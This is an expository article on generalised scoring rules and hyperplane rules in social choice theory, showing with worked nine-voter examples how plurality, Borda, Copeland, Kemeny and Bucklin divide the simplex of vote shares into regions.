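# Generalised scoring rules and hyperplane voting rules

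## How an election becomes a point in a space of vote shares

Generalised scoring rules are a class of voting rules studied in social choice theory, the field concerned with how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Such a rule converts each vote into a list of numbers, adds the lists up, and picks the winner using only the order of the totals. An election can also be described as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters who hold each possible ranking of the candidates. A hyperplane rule divides the space of these points with finitely many hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries like a straight line across a sheet of paper but in higher dimensions, and gives the same outcome everywhere within a piece. The two definitions describe the same class of rules, which includes essentially every standard voting rule, as Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) point out in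 *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*. A single argument about boundaries and pieces can therefore apply to many voting rules at once.

### Votes, rules and ties

Suppose n voters each rank all m candidates from best to worst, without ties. The ranking a>b>c puts a first, b second and c third. There are m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1 possible rankings, so three candidates allow six and four allow 24. A profile is the list of all n votes, one ranking per voter.

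A voting rule takes any profile and returns the winner or winners. If there are two or more winners, they are tied, and a group with only one post to fill then needs a tie-breaking method, such as alphabetical order, a lottery or the chair's vote. Flanigan and colleagues let the rule return every tied candidate. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) uses rules that return exactly one winner, so tie-breaking is already part of the rule.

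The difference matters because a rule that breaks every tie must violate one of two basic fairness requirements. Under an anonymous rule, the outcome does not depend on who cast which vote. A neutral rule treats the candidates alike, so if two candidates' names are swapped on every ballot, they are also swapped in the outcome. Suppose one voter submits a>b and another submits b>a. Swapping the names only exchanges the two voters' ballots. Neutrality then requires the winner to change, while anonymity requires it to stay the same, so no rule with both properties can name a single winner here. Alphabetical tie-breaking violates neutrality, and the chair's casting vote violates anonymity.

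### From a list of votes to six shares

In our running example, nine voters rank the candidates a, b and c. Four rank them a>b>c, three rank them b>c>a and two rank them c>b>a.

| Ranking | Voters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 4 | 4/9 |
| a>c>b | 0 | 0 |
| b>a>c | 0 | 0 |
| b>c>a | 3 | 3/9 |
| c>a>b | 0 | 0 |
| c>b>a | 2 | 2/9 |

The middle column leaves out the voters' names, which an anonymous rule doesn't use. With nine voters and six rankings, this reduces 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible profiles to 2,002 possible lists of counts. The counts in the table fit 1,260 different profiles. Some writers, including Donald Saari, use "profile" for the list of counts itself.

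The last column also omits the size of the electorate. This is safe only if the rule is homogeneous, meaning that its outcome stays the same when every vote is copied the same number of times. Ninety voters who split 40, 30 and 20 over the same three rankings produce the same column of shares as the original nine, so a homogeneous rule must give both elections the same outcome. *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) states that a rule is anonymous exactly when its outcome depends only on the counts, and both anonymous and homogeneous exactly when its outcome depends only on the shares.

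Most rules pass the second test, but Dodgson's rule is one exception. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to beat every rival head to head. Copying the electorate can change the winner. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) note in *Continuous Computational Social Choice* that the mathematician H. Peyton Young called such behaviour an "absurdity".

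The list of shares is the election's histogram. With the rankings in the order of the table, the histogram of the nine-voter election is

(4/9, 0, 0, 3/9, 0, 2/9).

Any six non-negative numbers that sum to one can form such a list, and histogram space is the set of all these lists. Any five of the shares determine the sixth, so the space has five dimensions even though each point has six coordinates. The space is a simplex, as are the line segment, the triangle and the tetrahedron. For m candidates the dimension is m! − 1, which is 23 for four candidates and 119 for five.

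At each of the six corners of the five-dimensional simplex, all voters hold the same ranking, and at the centre each ranking has a sixth of the voters. If one of the two c>b>a voters in the example switches to b>c>a, one ninth moves from the c>b>a coordinate to the b>c>a coordinate, and the new point is (4/9, 0, 0, 4/9, 0, 1/9). In an electorate of n voters, changing k ballots moves the point by at most 2k/n, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. The maximum distance that a fixed number of voters can move the point therefore shrinks as the electorate grows. Pooling two electorates gives a weighted average of their histograms, so the combined election lies on the straight line between the two.

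Only points with rational coordinates correspond to actual elections, and each corresponds to infinitely many, one for every number of voters that is a multiple of the coordinates' lowest common denominator. Including the remaining points fills the gaps, which lets us speak of lines, distances and volumes, but the filled-in space can differ from real elections. With two candidates, for example, the space is a segment. Under majority rule, each candidate wins on one half of it and they tie at the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), which no election with an odd number of voters can produce.

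For some questions the gaps are important. Koutecký and colleagues study election bribery, the problem of finding the cheapest way to pay voters to change their ballots. Under the Borda count, a points rule, one version of the problem is NP-hard when the briber must buy whole voters, but solvable in polynomial time when the briber can buy any fraction of the electorate. A result about shares therefore does not necessarily hold for whole voters.

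### Points and head-to-head majorities

Positional scoring rules are the simplest rules to express in shares. Each rule fixes weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ, not all equal. A candidate gets w₁ points for each first place, w₂ for each second place and so on, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With three candidates, plurality uses the weights (1, 0, 0), the Borda count uses (2, 1, 0) and veto uses (1, 1, 0).

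Dividing every total by n changes no comparison between them, which is how Saari (1986), in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, passes from numbers of voters to fractions. If h(abc) is the share of voters with a>b>c, and so on, then candidate a's average score is

w₁(h(abc) + h(acb)) + w₂(h(bac) + h(cab)) + w₃(h(bca) + h(cba)).

In the nine-voter election, the scores are (4w₁ + 5w₃)/9 for a, (3w₁ + 6w₂)/9 for b and (2w₁ + 3w₂ + 4w₃)/9 for c. Each score is a sum of vote shares multiplied by constant weights, so it is a linear function of the point.

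The choice of weights can decide the election. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives an example with eleven voters: three with a>b>c, two with a>c>b, two with b>c>a and four with c>b>a. Plurality elects a with five first places, veto elects b with nine points to c's eight, and the Borda count elects c with 12 points to b's 11 and a's 10. Saari also reports a calculation made with Maria Tataru for close races in large electorates, where votes spread evenly on average over the six rankings. In these races, different positional rules rank the three candidates differently with probability 0.69.

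Rules in a second tradition compare candidates two at a time instead of using points. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate by a majority in these comparisons. Candidate a beats b when the share of voters who rank a above b, h(abc) + h(acb) + h(cab), exceeds one half. In the nine-voter election, b beats a by five votes to four and c by seven to two, so b is the Condorcet winner. An election may have no Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters have the rankings a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

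A ranking by points can differ sharply from what majorities prefer. *The Optimal Ranking Method is the Borda Count* (Saari, 1985) gives an example similar to the running one, in which nine people choose a drink. Four rank beer over wine over water, three rank water over wine over beer, and two rank wine over beer over water. Plurality places wine last, although majorities prefer it to beer and to water.

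### Where the picture comes from

Hadjibeyli and Wilson trace the use of the simplex back at least to Young, who in 1975 treated profiles as points to prove a theorem about scoring rules. Saari then built a research programme on it, the "geometry of voting", in which a rule divides the simplex into regions that belong to different candidates. His 1986 paper used dimensions to explain why paradoxes are so common. With three candidates, a positional tally reduces a five-dimensional histogram to a two-dimensional result (three average scores with a fixed sum). Many different histograms therefore have the same tally, and their pairwise majorities can differ.

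Saari's later paper *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) splits the six-dimensional space of counts into four mutually perpendicular parts. One dimension adds the same number of voters to every ranking and changes no comparison. Two dimensions hold the "Basic" profiles, on which all positional rules and all pairwise votes agree. Another dimension affects pairwise votes but not positional results. The last two create all the differences among positional rules without changing the pairwise rankings. Saari concluded that the Borda count is sound and the Condorcet winner suspect as a standard. One can use his coordinates without accepting that conclusion, which rests on a judgement about which combinations of votes ought to cancel out.

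In *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory*, Daugherty (2007) recast several of Saari's results in algebraic terms. *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (2010) focuses on the boundaries between the candidates' regions, because the directions of these boundaries determine when a voter can gain by misreporting a ranking.

### Axioms as sets of points

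Social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are desirable properties of a rule. To fit the geometric picture, Flanigan and colleagues define an axiom as a function that, given a rule, labels every profile true or false. A profile labelled false is a counterexample. Condorcet consistency, for instance, is true at a profile if the rule elects the Condorcet winner or if there isn't one. In the nine-voter election, plurality elects a although b is the Condorcet winner, so the point (4/9, 0, 0, 3/9, 0, 2/9) is a counterexample for plurality. Another axiom, resolvability, is true wherever the rule elects a single winner. For majority rule with two candidates, it fails only at the midpoint of the segment.

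Some labels depend on the number of voters as well as on the shares. One example is the requirement that no two voters can change the winner by changing their ballots. Under plurality, the nine-voter election fails this requirement, because a leads b by one first place and the two c>b>a voters could put b ahead. With 900 voters in the same proportions, a leads by 100 and the requirement holds. Axioms like this one have a separate set of failures for each number of voters, all inside the same space.

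Traditionally, a rule satisfies an axiom only if it has no counterexample. By that standard, every rule fails some axiom. The best-known result of this kind, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, covers rules that always name one winner and under which at least three candidates can win. Unless such a rule follows one fixed voter, there is some profile at which a voter does better by misreporting. The traditional standard treats a rule that fails an axiom over a large part of the space the same as one that fails only at a few contrived points, but the geometric picture shows the difference.

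Working out which rules satisfy which axioms has been slow, because there are dozens of each and researchers have usually studied one pair at a time. Thirty rules and thirty axioms already make nine hundred pairs. *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules* cites a count of more than forty separate axiomatic characterisations by 1998 for the positional scoring rules alone. Flanigan and colleagues make a similar complaint about recent research on whether axiom failures survive small random changes to the votes. They say this research "mostly analyzed axioms one by one", with intricate proofs that give precise answers for particular rules but do not explain the patterns across rules and axioms.

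## Two definitions of the class and why they agree

Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer introduced generalised scoring rules in 2008, in *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability*. They wanted one theorem about strategic voting that would cover many rules. Their definition adds up points as positional scoring rules do, but a total need not belong to a candidate. Mossel and colleagues described the same class through its regions in histogram space, in a paper published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in December 2013.

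### Adding scores and comparing totals

A generalised scoring rule consists of two functions, f and g. The function f turns each ranking into a list of k real numbers, the ranking's score vector. The rule adds the score vectors of all n voters, component by component, and the decision function g picks the winner from the k totals. If the votes are σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, then

winner = g(f(σ₁) + f(σ₂) + … + f(σₙ)).

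The number k is the order of the rule. It can be larger or smaller than the number of candidates, because a component doesn't have to represent a candidate. One component might count the voters who rank a above b, and another might count the voters who would rank a first if c dropped out.

The definition's one restriction on g is that it must be compatible, meaning that it gives the same winner for equivalent lists of totals. Two lists y and z are equivalent if their components are in the same order, so that yᵢ ≥ yⱼ exactly when zᵢ ≥ zⱼ, for every pair i and j. For example, (10, 7, 7) and (3, 1, 1) are equivalent because in both the first component is the largest and the other two are equal. A compatible g must give the same winner for both, even though the first component leads by three points in one list and two in the other.

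A compatible g is therefore a table with one entry for each possible ordering of the components, including orderings with ties. There are three such orderings for two components, 13 for three and 75 for four. The entries need not be sensible, so a rule that elects the candidate with the fewest first places or one that always elects candidate a is also a generalised scoring rule.

Without the restriction on g, every anonymous rule would qualify. If k = m!, each ranking can have its own component, scoring 1 there and 0 in all the others. Each total is then the number of voters who hold the corresponding ranking. An anonymous rule depends only on these numbers, so an unrestricted g could reproduce any such rule.

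Some of these rules behave strangely. Mossel and colleagues give an example in which the candidates are numbered 1 to m. The rule adds up the numbers of the voters' first choices, divides the sum by m and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder (or candidate m if the remainder is zero). In the nine-voter election, with a, b and c as 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16. The remainder is 1, so a wins. If one voter moves b to the top in place of a, the sum becomes 17 and b wins. Any single voter can always elect any candidate. The rule also isn't homogeneous, because doubling the electorate gives a sum of 32, which elects b.

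This rule needs only one component if g is unrestricted. But with one component there are no totals to compare, so a compatible g must elect the same candidate in every election. More generally, compatibility makes a rule homogeneous, because multiplying all the totals by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

The size of a lead can still matter if f takes it into account. *How Private Is Your Voting?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) studies α-majority rules for two candidates, under which a wins if at least a share α of the voters choose a, and b wins otherwise. Two components are enough to write such a rule if f gives each a>b vote the scores (1 − α, 0) and each b>a vote the scores (0, α). If n(a) of the n voters choose a and the other n(b) choose b, the totals are (1 − α)n(a) and αn(b), and the first is at least as large as the second exactly when n(a) ≥ αn. With α = 2/3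 and nine voters who split six to three, both totals equal 2, so a has just enough support to win.

Xia and Conitzer's original definition also allows a partition of the components into groups, with g comparing components only within a group. Mossel and colleagues leave the partition out and lose no rules, because a function that uses only some of the comparisons is still compatible. The partition keeps unnecessary comparisons out of the description, though. For example, a runoff among three candidates in which the last-placed candidate drops out might use three totals for the first round and two for each of the three possible final rounds. These nine components allow 36 comparisons, but if each possible round has its own group, the rule needs only six. Each comparison will turn out to correspond to a hyperplane, so the partition also reduces the number of hyperplanes.

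### Cutting histogram space

The definition by Mossel and colleagues starts with a finite number ℓ of hyperplanes in histogram space. Each hyperplane divides the space into its two sides and the hyperplane itself. Points with the same position relative to every hyperplane form a region, so there are at most 3^ℓ regions. A function F assigns a candidate to each point and must be constant on each region. The rule elects F(h), where h is the election's histogram. The same F applies to electorates of every size.

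For majority rule with two candidates, the only hyperplane is the midpoint of the segment. The midpoint is its own region, so F can break a tie there in either direction. An α-majority rule moves the dividing point from 1/2 to α. If α is irrational, such as 1/√2, no election can fall exactly on the dividing point, so the value of F there never matters.

Neighbouring regions can have the same winner, so part of a hyperplane may not separate different outcomes. A point is on a rule's boundary only if points with a different outcome lie arbitrarily close to it. The boundary of a hyperplane rule lies entirely on the hyperplanes but may not cover all of them.

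Mossel and colleagues point out that a rule whose boundary lies on finitely many hyperplanes need not be a hyperplane rule. For example, a three-candidate plurality rule could break ties for first place between a and b by using c's share of the first-place votes, written as a fraction in lowest terms. Candidate a wins if the numerator is odd, and b wins if it is even. This tie-break affects only points on the hyperplane where a and b tie, so the boundary is the same as for ordinary plurality. But the winner switches infinitely often along that hyperplane, so no finite number of additional hyperplanes can separate a's points from b's. Any rule whose boundary lies on finitely many hyperplanes still agrees with some hyperplane rule everywhere except on the hyperplanes themselves.

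One technical step remains before we can compare the definitions. A hyperplane in histogram space has an equation of the form u · h = c, where u is a list of m! coefficients and u · h is the sum of the shares multiplied by their coefficients. The constant c need not be zero. Sums of scores have no constant term, though, so they can only produce equations with zero on the right. Mossel and colleagues say that one can treat every hyperplane of the simplex as a hyperplane through the origin of the m!-dimensional space. The reason is that the shares sum to one, so c equals c times the sum of the shares. Moving this to the left-hand side gives

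(u − c**1**) · h = 0,

where **1** is the list of m! ones. Subtracting c from each coefficient therefore removes the constant without changing where the hyperplane cuts the simplex.

For the two-thirds majority rule, the equation h(ab) = 2/3 becomes (1/3)h(ab) − (2/3)h(ba) = 0. Geometrically, this is like having a straight line on a floor and a lamp hanging above the floor, with exactly one plane containing both. Here the simplex is the floor and the origin is the lamp. The constant can be removed only when the histogram includes all m! shares. Flanigan and colleagues leave out the last share, so the constant has to stay in their coordinates.

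### From hyperplanes to scores

Mossel and colleagues prove that the two classes coincide. Suppose a hyperplane rule uses the hyperplanes u₁ · h = 0, …, u_ℓ · h = 0. The list uⱼ is a normal vector of its hyperplane, meaning that it points at a right angle to it. Give each ranking π the ℓ + 1 scores

f(π) = (u₁(π), u₂(π), …, u_ℓ(π), 0),

where uⱼ(π) is the coefficient of π in uⱼ. Each voter with ranking π adds uⱼ(π) to the total in component j, so this total is n(uⱼ · h). It is positive on one side of the hyperplane, negative on the other side and zero on the hyperplane itself. The last total is always zero. Comparing each of the other totals with it gives the position of the histogram relative to every hyperplane, and these positions identify the region. Let g return the value of F on that region. If a combination of positions matches no region, g can return any candidate, because no election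 produces that combination.

We still have to check that g is compatible. In two equivalent lists, each component compares the same way with the last one. If the last component is zero in both lists, each other component has the same sign in both, so the lists lead to the same region and the same winner. For a list that ends in any other number, we define g by first subtracting that number from every component, which makes the last component zero and keeps the order unchanged.

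The proof would fail without the extra zero. For majority rule with two candidates, the normal vector gives a score of 1 to a>b and −1 to b>a, so the total is a's lead over b. The sign of this total decides the election, but a compatible g cannot depend on the sign of a single number. Adding the zero as a second component lets g compare the total with zero instead.

### From scores to hyperplanes

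Now suppose we have a generalised scoring rule with functions f and g and order k. Choose two components p and q, and write f_p(π) and f_q(π) for the scores that they give to the ranking π. Since nh(π) voters hold the ranking π, the total in p minus the total in q is

n × (the sum over all rankings π of [f_p(π) − f_q(π)] × h(π)).

Apart from the positive factor n, this is a linear function of the histogram. It is zero on a hyperplane through the origin, positive on one side and negative on the other. Each pair of components therefore gives one hyperplane, for a total of at most k(k − 1)/2. Within a region all these differences keep their signs, so the order of the totals stays the same. A compatible g then returns the same winner throughout the region, as the definition of a hyperplane rule requires.

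Some pairs give no hyperplane that cuts the simplex. For example, if p gets one point more than q from every ranking, p leads in every election, so comparing them doesn't distinguish between elections. Koutecký and colleagues describe the regions in the same way, as unions of cells cut out by equations between coordinates of the total score vector.

Mossel and colleagues give a longer proof of this direction. They consider all lists of m! non-negative rational numbers except the list of zeros, and group them by the order of their total scores. If component p leads component q in two electorates, it also leads when they pool their votes, and it still leads if either electorate grows in proportion. Each group is therefore a convex cone over the rational numbers, meaning that it contains every positive rational multiple of its members and every rational mixture of them. There are finitely many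 of these cones, they don't overlap, and together they contain every list.

The paper then applies a theorem that J. H. B. Kemperman published in 1986. It implies that only hyperplanes can divide a finite-dimensional space into finitely many disjoint convex cones. In a plane, for instance, the pieces must be wedges with straight edges, half-lines and similar shapes. The theorem's proof uses the fact that a hyperplane through the origin can separate any two disjoint convex cones. If a cone has the full dimension of the space, its interior is the part of the space that lies on its side of every separating hyperplane. The same argument then applies to the cone's lower-dimensional faces, and so on down to dimension zero. An appendix adapts the theorem to rational points with non-negative coordinates.

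For a rule that already has scores, the direct argument is simpler and shows which hyperplanes the rule uses. Kemperman's theorem is more useful when there are no scores. It requires only finitely many groups of elections, each closed under pooling and scaling. This requirement is close to finite local consistency, which Xia and Conitzer used in 2009 to characterise the class.

Converting a rule from one definition to the other can make its description longer. A rule with k components may need k(k − 1)/2 hyperplanes, and the proof uses ℓ + 1 components for a rule with ℓ hyperplanes. The same rule can therefore have descriptions of different orders.

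A small number of hyperplanes can also create a very large number of regions. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival they beat head to head and half a point for each tie, and elects the candidate with the most points. With ten candidates it needs 45 hyperplanes, one for each pair. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that every combination of majorities occurs in some election, so these hyperplanes create 2⁴⁵ regions (about 35 trillion), not counting ties. Koutecký and colleagues note that one candidate's winning set may consist of exponentially many cells even if the number of hyperplanes grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, and they use a narrower class for their study of bribery. The two definitions cover the same rules, but this doesn't guarantee that one can compute with those rules quickly.

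### Plurality with three candidates

Plurality shows all the parts at work. Its score vectors are (1, 0, 0) for the two rankings with a on top, (0, 1, 0) for the two with b on top and (0, 0, 1) for the two with c on top. Dividing the totals by n gives the shares of first places:

A = h(abc) + h(acb), B = h(bac) + h(bca), C = h(cab) + h(cba).

The three comparisons give the hyperplanes A = B, A = C and B = C. With the rankings in the order abc, acb, bac, bca, cab, cba, their normal vectors are (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1).

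Three hyperplanes allow 3³ = 27 combinations of signs, but only 13 can occur. Six are strict orders of A, B and C. Another six have exactly one tied pair, since there are three ways to choose the pair and it can be ahead of or behind the third candidate. In the last, all three are tied.

| Order of the totals | Sign of A − B | Sign of A − C | Sign of B − C | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
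| A > B > C | + | + | + | a |
| A > C > B | + | + | − | a |
| A > B = C | + | + | 0 | a |
| B > A > C | − | + | + | b |
| B > C > A | − | − | + | b |
| B > A = C | − | 0 | + | b |
| C > A > B | + | − | − | c |
| C > B > A | − | − | − | c |
| C > A = B | 0 | − | − | c |
| A = B > C | 0 | + | + | a and b tied |
| A = C > B | + | 0 | − | a and c tied |
| B = C > A | − | − | 0 | b and c tied |
| A = B = C | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tied |

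The other 14 combinations are contradictory. Two are cycles, such as A > B, B > C and C > A. Six have two equalities without the third. The other six have one equality but place the two equal totals on different sides of the third.

In the nine-voter election, the totals are 4, 3 and 2, so all three signs are positive and a wins. The first half of the proof, which uses the normal vectors as scores, gives a second description of plurality. A vote with a on top then has the scores (1, 1, 0, 0), a vote with b on top has (−1, 0, 1, 0) and a vote with c on top has (0, −1, −1, 0). The nine votes add up to (1, 2, 1, 0). The first three totals exceed the last, so all three signs are again positive. This description has order four, while the original has order three. Order two is too small, because two components give only one hyperplane, and one hyperplane cannot separate three winners who each win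 on a full-dimensional part of the space.

The six strict orders correspond to five-dimensional regions of histogram space. The regions with one tied pair have four dimensions, and the region where all three tie has three. In the triangle of possible values of A, B and C, these regions appear as six sectors, six line segments and the centre point. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) describes the general pattern. For several scores, the hyperplanes where two scores are equal form the braid arrangement. The regions between them correspond to the strict rankings of the scores, and crossing one hyperplane reverses the order of one pair.

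The hyperplane B = C, where b and c have equally many first places, belongs to plurality's boundary only where b and c each have at least as many first places as a. Where a has more first places than either rival, a wins on the hyperplane and on both sides of it.

A single-winner rule requires filling in the last four rows of the table. Alphabetical tie-breaking assigns a to three of them and b to the row where only b and c tie. But g can assign any candidate to any row. Keeping plurality's scores and changing only the table therefore gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 different single-winner rules, most of which would be undesirable in practice.

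### Rules that return tied winners

Both definitions extend easily to rules that return several winners, by making the outcome on each region a set of candidates. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) calls these generalised irresolute scoring rules, where "irresolute" means that a rule may return ties. Such a rule has K hyperplanes through the origin, and a histogram's signature lists its sign (+, − or 0) for each hyperplane. A function g assigns a non-empty set of winners to every signature. If the set always has exactly one member, the rule is an ordinary generalised scoring rule. Xia computes the signature from the numbers of voters instead of their shares, which gives the same signs.

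A signature is feasible if some point has it. It is atomic if it contains no zeros, which means that a histogram with that signature lies on none of the hyperplanes. The table for plurality lists the 13 feasible signatures, six of which are atomic.

Tie-breaking turns an irresolute rule into one with a single winner, but the resulting rule stays in the class only if the tie-breaking method depends only on the signature. A fixed alphabetical order meets this condition, but using the first voter's ballot does not, because the signature doesn't record who cast which vote. A method that favours a when the number of voters is odd and b when it is even also fails, because copying the electorate can change the winner.

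Flanigan and colleagues call a hyperplane rule decisive if it returns a single winner at every profile that lies on none of its hyperplanes, and non-decisive otherwise. In Xia's terms, a rule is decisive if every feasible atomic signature has exactly one winner. Plurality is decisive because its six strict orders each have one winner and ties occur only on the hyperplanes.

Copeland's rule is non-decisive. Suppose the voters split equally over the three rankings of the earlier majority cycle, a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. Each candidate beats one rival and gets one Copeland point, so all three tie. With 900 voters, each of these majorities is 600 to 300. Changing one ballot moves at most one vote from the larger side to the smaller, so any 149 voters could change their ballots in any way without breaking the tie. The histogram lies well inside a five-dimensional region in which all three candidates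 win.

Whether a rule is decisive does not depend on which hyperplanes describe it. If a rule returns a tie at a point off its hyperplanes, it returns the same tie throughout a region with the full dimension of the space. A finite number of hyperplanes cannot cover such a region, so any other choice of hyperplanes also leaves some of these ties off them.

A decisive rule still has to specify what happens on the hyperplanes, and Xia studies a natural way to do this. An irresolute rule is continuous if a candidate who wins at every point of a sequence that approaches a histogram also wins at that histogram. It is minimally continuous if removing any winners would make it discontinuous. Xia proves that a rule is minimally continuous exactly when each atomic signature has one winner and the winners at any other signature are exactly the winners in the full-dimensional regions that meet there.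 The outcomes off the hyperplanes then determine all the ties. For plurality, the region A = B > C touches the regions A > B > C and B > A > C, so its winners are a and b. All positional scoring rules are minimally continuous, and so are rules that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest positional score.

Plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is decisive but not continuous, because a wins when A = B > C, while b wins at points arbitrarily close to that tie. Copeland's rule also fails continuity. If a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie, then a wins alone with a score of 1.5. The slightest shift towards c in the contest between a and c creates a cycle, and all three win.

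Mossel and colleagues make Copeland's rule a single-winner hyperplane rule by breaking ties in favour of the same candidate throughout each region. The choice of hyperplanes determines which tie-breaking rules are possible. If the hyperplanes record only who beats whom, the rule must elect the same candidate whenever a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Xia also describes Copeland's rule with a larger set of hyperplanes, which compare the sizes of the majorities. With this set, the rule could instead break ties in favour of the candidate with the largest majority in the cycle. Xia uses the smaller set when tie-breaking must depend only on who beats whom.

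## How plurality, Borda, approval and other familiar rules fit

Nearly every familiar voting rule is a generalised scoring rule. Dodgson's and Young's rules are not, because neither is homogeneous, although Xia and Conitzer wrote in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* that they knew of no commonly studied rule outside the class. Showing that a rule fits is mainly a matter of choosing the components. The decision function uses only the order of the totals, so any sum or threshold that a rule needs must have its own component.

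### One component for each candidate

A positional scoring rule needs only m components, one per candidate, and has m(m − 1)/2 hyperplanes, one for each pair of candidates. Besides plurality, Borda and veto, this family includes k-approval, which gives one point to each of the top k candidates on a ballot. k-approval is the same as plurality when k = 1 and veto when k = m − 1, so with three candidates there is no k-approval rule between these two.

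In the equation of the hyperplane where a and b tie, each ranking's coefficient is the points it gives a minus the points it gives b. The table shows these coefficients for three candidates, with the head-to-head contest between a and b for comparison. The last column shows a's lead over b in the nine-voter election, where four voters rank the candidates a>b>c, three rank them b>c>a and two rank them c>b>a.

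| Rule | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba | a's lead over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Veto | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Borda | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Head to head | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Plurality is the only one of the four that puts a ahead of b, because the two c>b>a voters add nothing to either candidate's plurality score. It elects a, with totals of 4, 3 and 2 for a, b and c. Veto (4, 9 and 5) and Borda (8, 12 and 7) both elect b. Even a small weight on second place changes the plurality result. With weights (1, s, 0), a has 4 points and b has 3 + 6s, so b wins whenever s is greater than 1/6.

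### Pairwise counts

Let n(ab) be the number of voters who rank a above b. Many rules need only these counts, which take m(m − 1) components, one for each ordered pair of candidates, or six when there are three candidates. A vote for a>b>c adds 1 to n(ab), n(ac) and n(bc), and nothing to the other three. In the nine-voter election, b beats a by 5 to 4, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4.

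Copeland's rule compares n(ab) only with n(ba), so each of its hyperplanes corresponds to a tie in one head-to-head contest. Here b gets two points, c gets one and a gets none.

Under maximin, a candidate's score is the smallest number of voters who prefer them to any one rival, and the candidate with the highest score wins. The scores are 4 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c, so b wins again.

Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It elects the candidate at the top of the resulting ranking. In the example, it first accepts b over c and then the two 5–4 majorities, b over a and c over a, which gives the ranking b>c>a.

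Maximin and ranked pairs compare counts from different contests, so they need hyperplanes such as n(ab) = n(bc) in addition to those Copeland's rule uses. Some of these comparisons give the same hyperplane. For example, n(ab) = n(cd) is equivalent to n(ba) = n(dc), because n(ab) + n(ba) = n and n(cd) + n(dc) = n. With P contests, comparing all 2P counts gives exactly P² different hyperplanes, which is 9 for three candidates and 36 for four. Copeland's rule uses 3 for three candidates and 6 for four.

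*Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Integer Generalized Scoring Rules* (Xia, 2014) lists two more members that work from pairwise counts, Schulze's rule and Slater's rule. Schulze's rule measures each chain of majorities from one candidate to another by its weakest majority, which requires only the order of the counts. Slater's rule finds the ranking that agrees with the most majorities, whatever their size, so Copeland's hyperplanes are enough.

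All these rules elect b in the nine-voter election because b is the Condorcet winner. They can disagree when there isn't one. Suppose 40 voters have a>b>c, 35 have b>c>a and 25 have c>a>b. Then a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 60 to 40. Copeland's rule returns a three-way tie. Maximin elects a, whose worst result is 40 votes, compared with 35 for b and 25 for c. Ranked pairs accepts b over c and a over b but rejects c over a, so it also elects a.

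### Sums and thresholds

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the most pairwise agreements across all ballots and elects its top candidate. It needs one component for each of the m! possible rankings. Each ballot adds to each component the number of pairs of candidates it orders the same way as that component's ranking. The nine votes give 17 points to b>c>a, 16 to b>a>c, 15 to a>b>c, 12 to c>b>a, 11 to c>a>b and 10 to a>c>b, so b wins. Each hyperplane is where two rankings with different top candidates tie.

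Every total here is a sum of pairwise counts, so b>c>a gets 7 + 5 + 5 = 17. With three candidates the order of the counts is still enough, because Kemeny's rule resolves a cycle by reversing its smallest majority, but with four it is not. Suppose b beats c, b beats d and c beats d by 20 votes each, a beats b by 10, and c and d each beat a by 4. The ranking a>b>c>d goes against two majorities that add up to 8, and b>c>d>a goes against one majority of 10, so Kemeny's rule elects a. If c and d each beat a by 6 instead, the two majorities add up to 12 and b wins. The order of the pairwise counts is the same in both elections, so no compatible function of those counts can reproduce the rule.

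The number of components grows quickly, to 3,628,800 for ten candidates. This growth reflects the difficulty of finding the Kemeny winner, which Koutecký and colleagues list as complete for a complexity class that contains NP. Xia proves that for rules of this kind with whole-number scores, the difficulty comes from the number of candidates alone. If that number is fixed, the time to find the winner grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

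Bucklin voting counts each candidate's first places, then adds second places, third places and so on until at least one candidate passes a threshold of half the voters. The candidate with the highest count then wins. In the nine-voter election, the first-place counts for a, b and c are 4, 3 and 2, all below the threshold of 4.5. Adding second places gives 4, 9 and 5, so b and c both pass the threshold and b wins.

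The components are the number of voters who place each candidate in their top k, for each k from 1 to m − 1, and one extra component to which every ballot adds 1/2. The extra total is always n/2, so comparing a count with it shows whether the candidate has a majority. With three candidates this makes seven components. (Doubling all the scores makes them whole numbers.)

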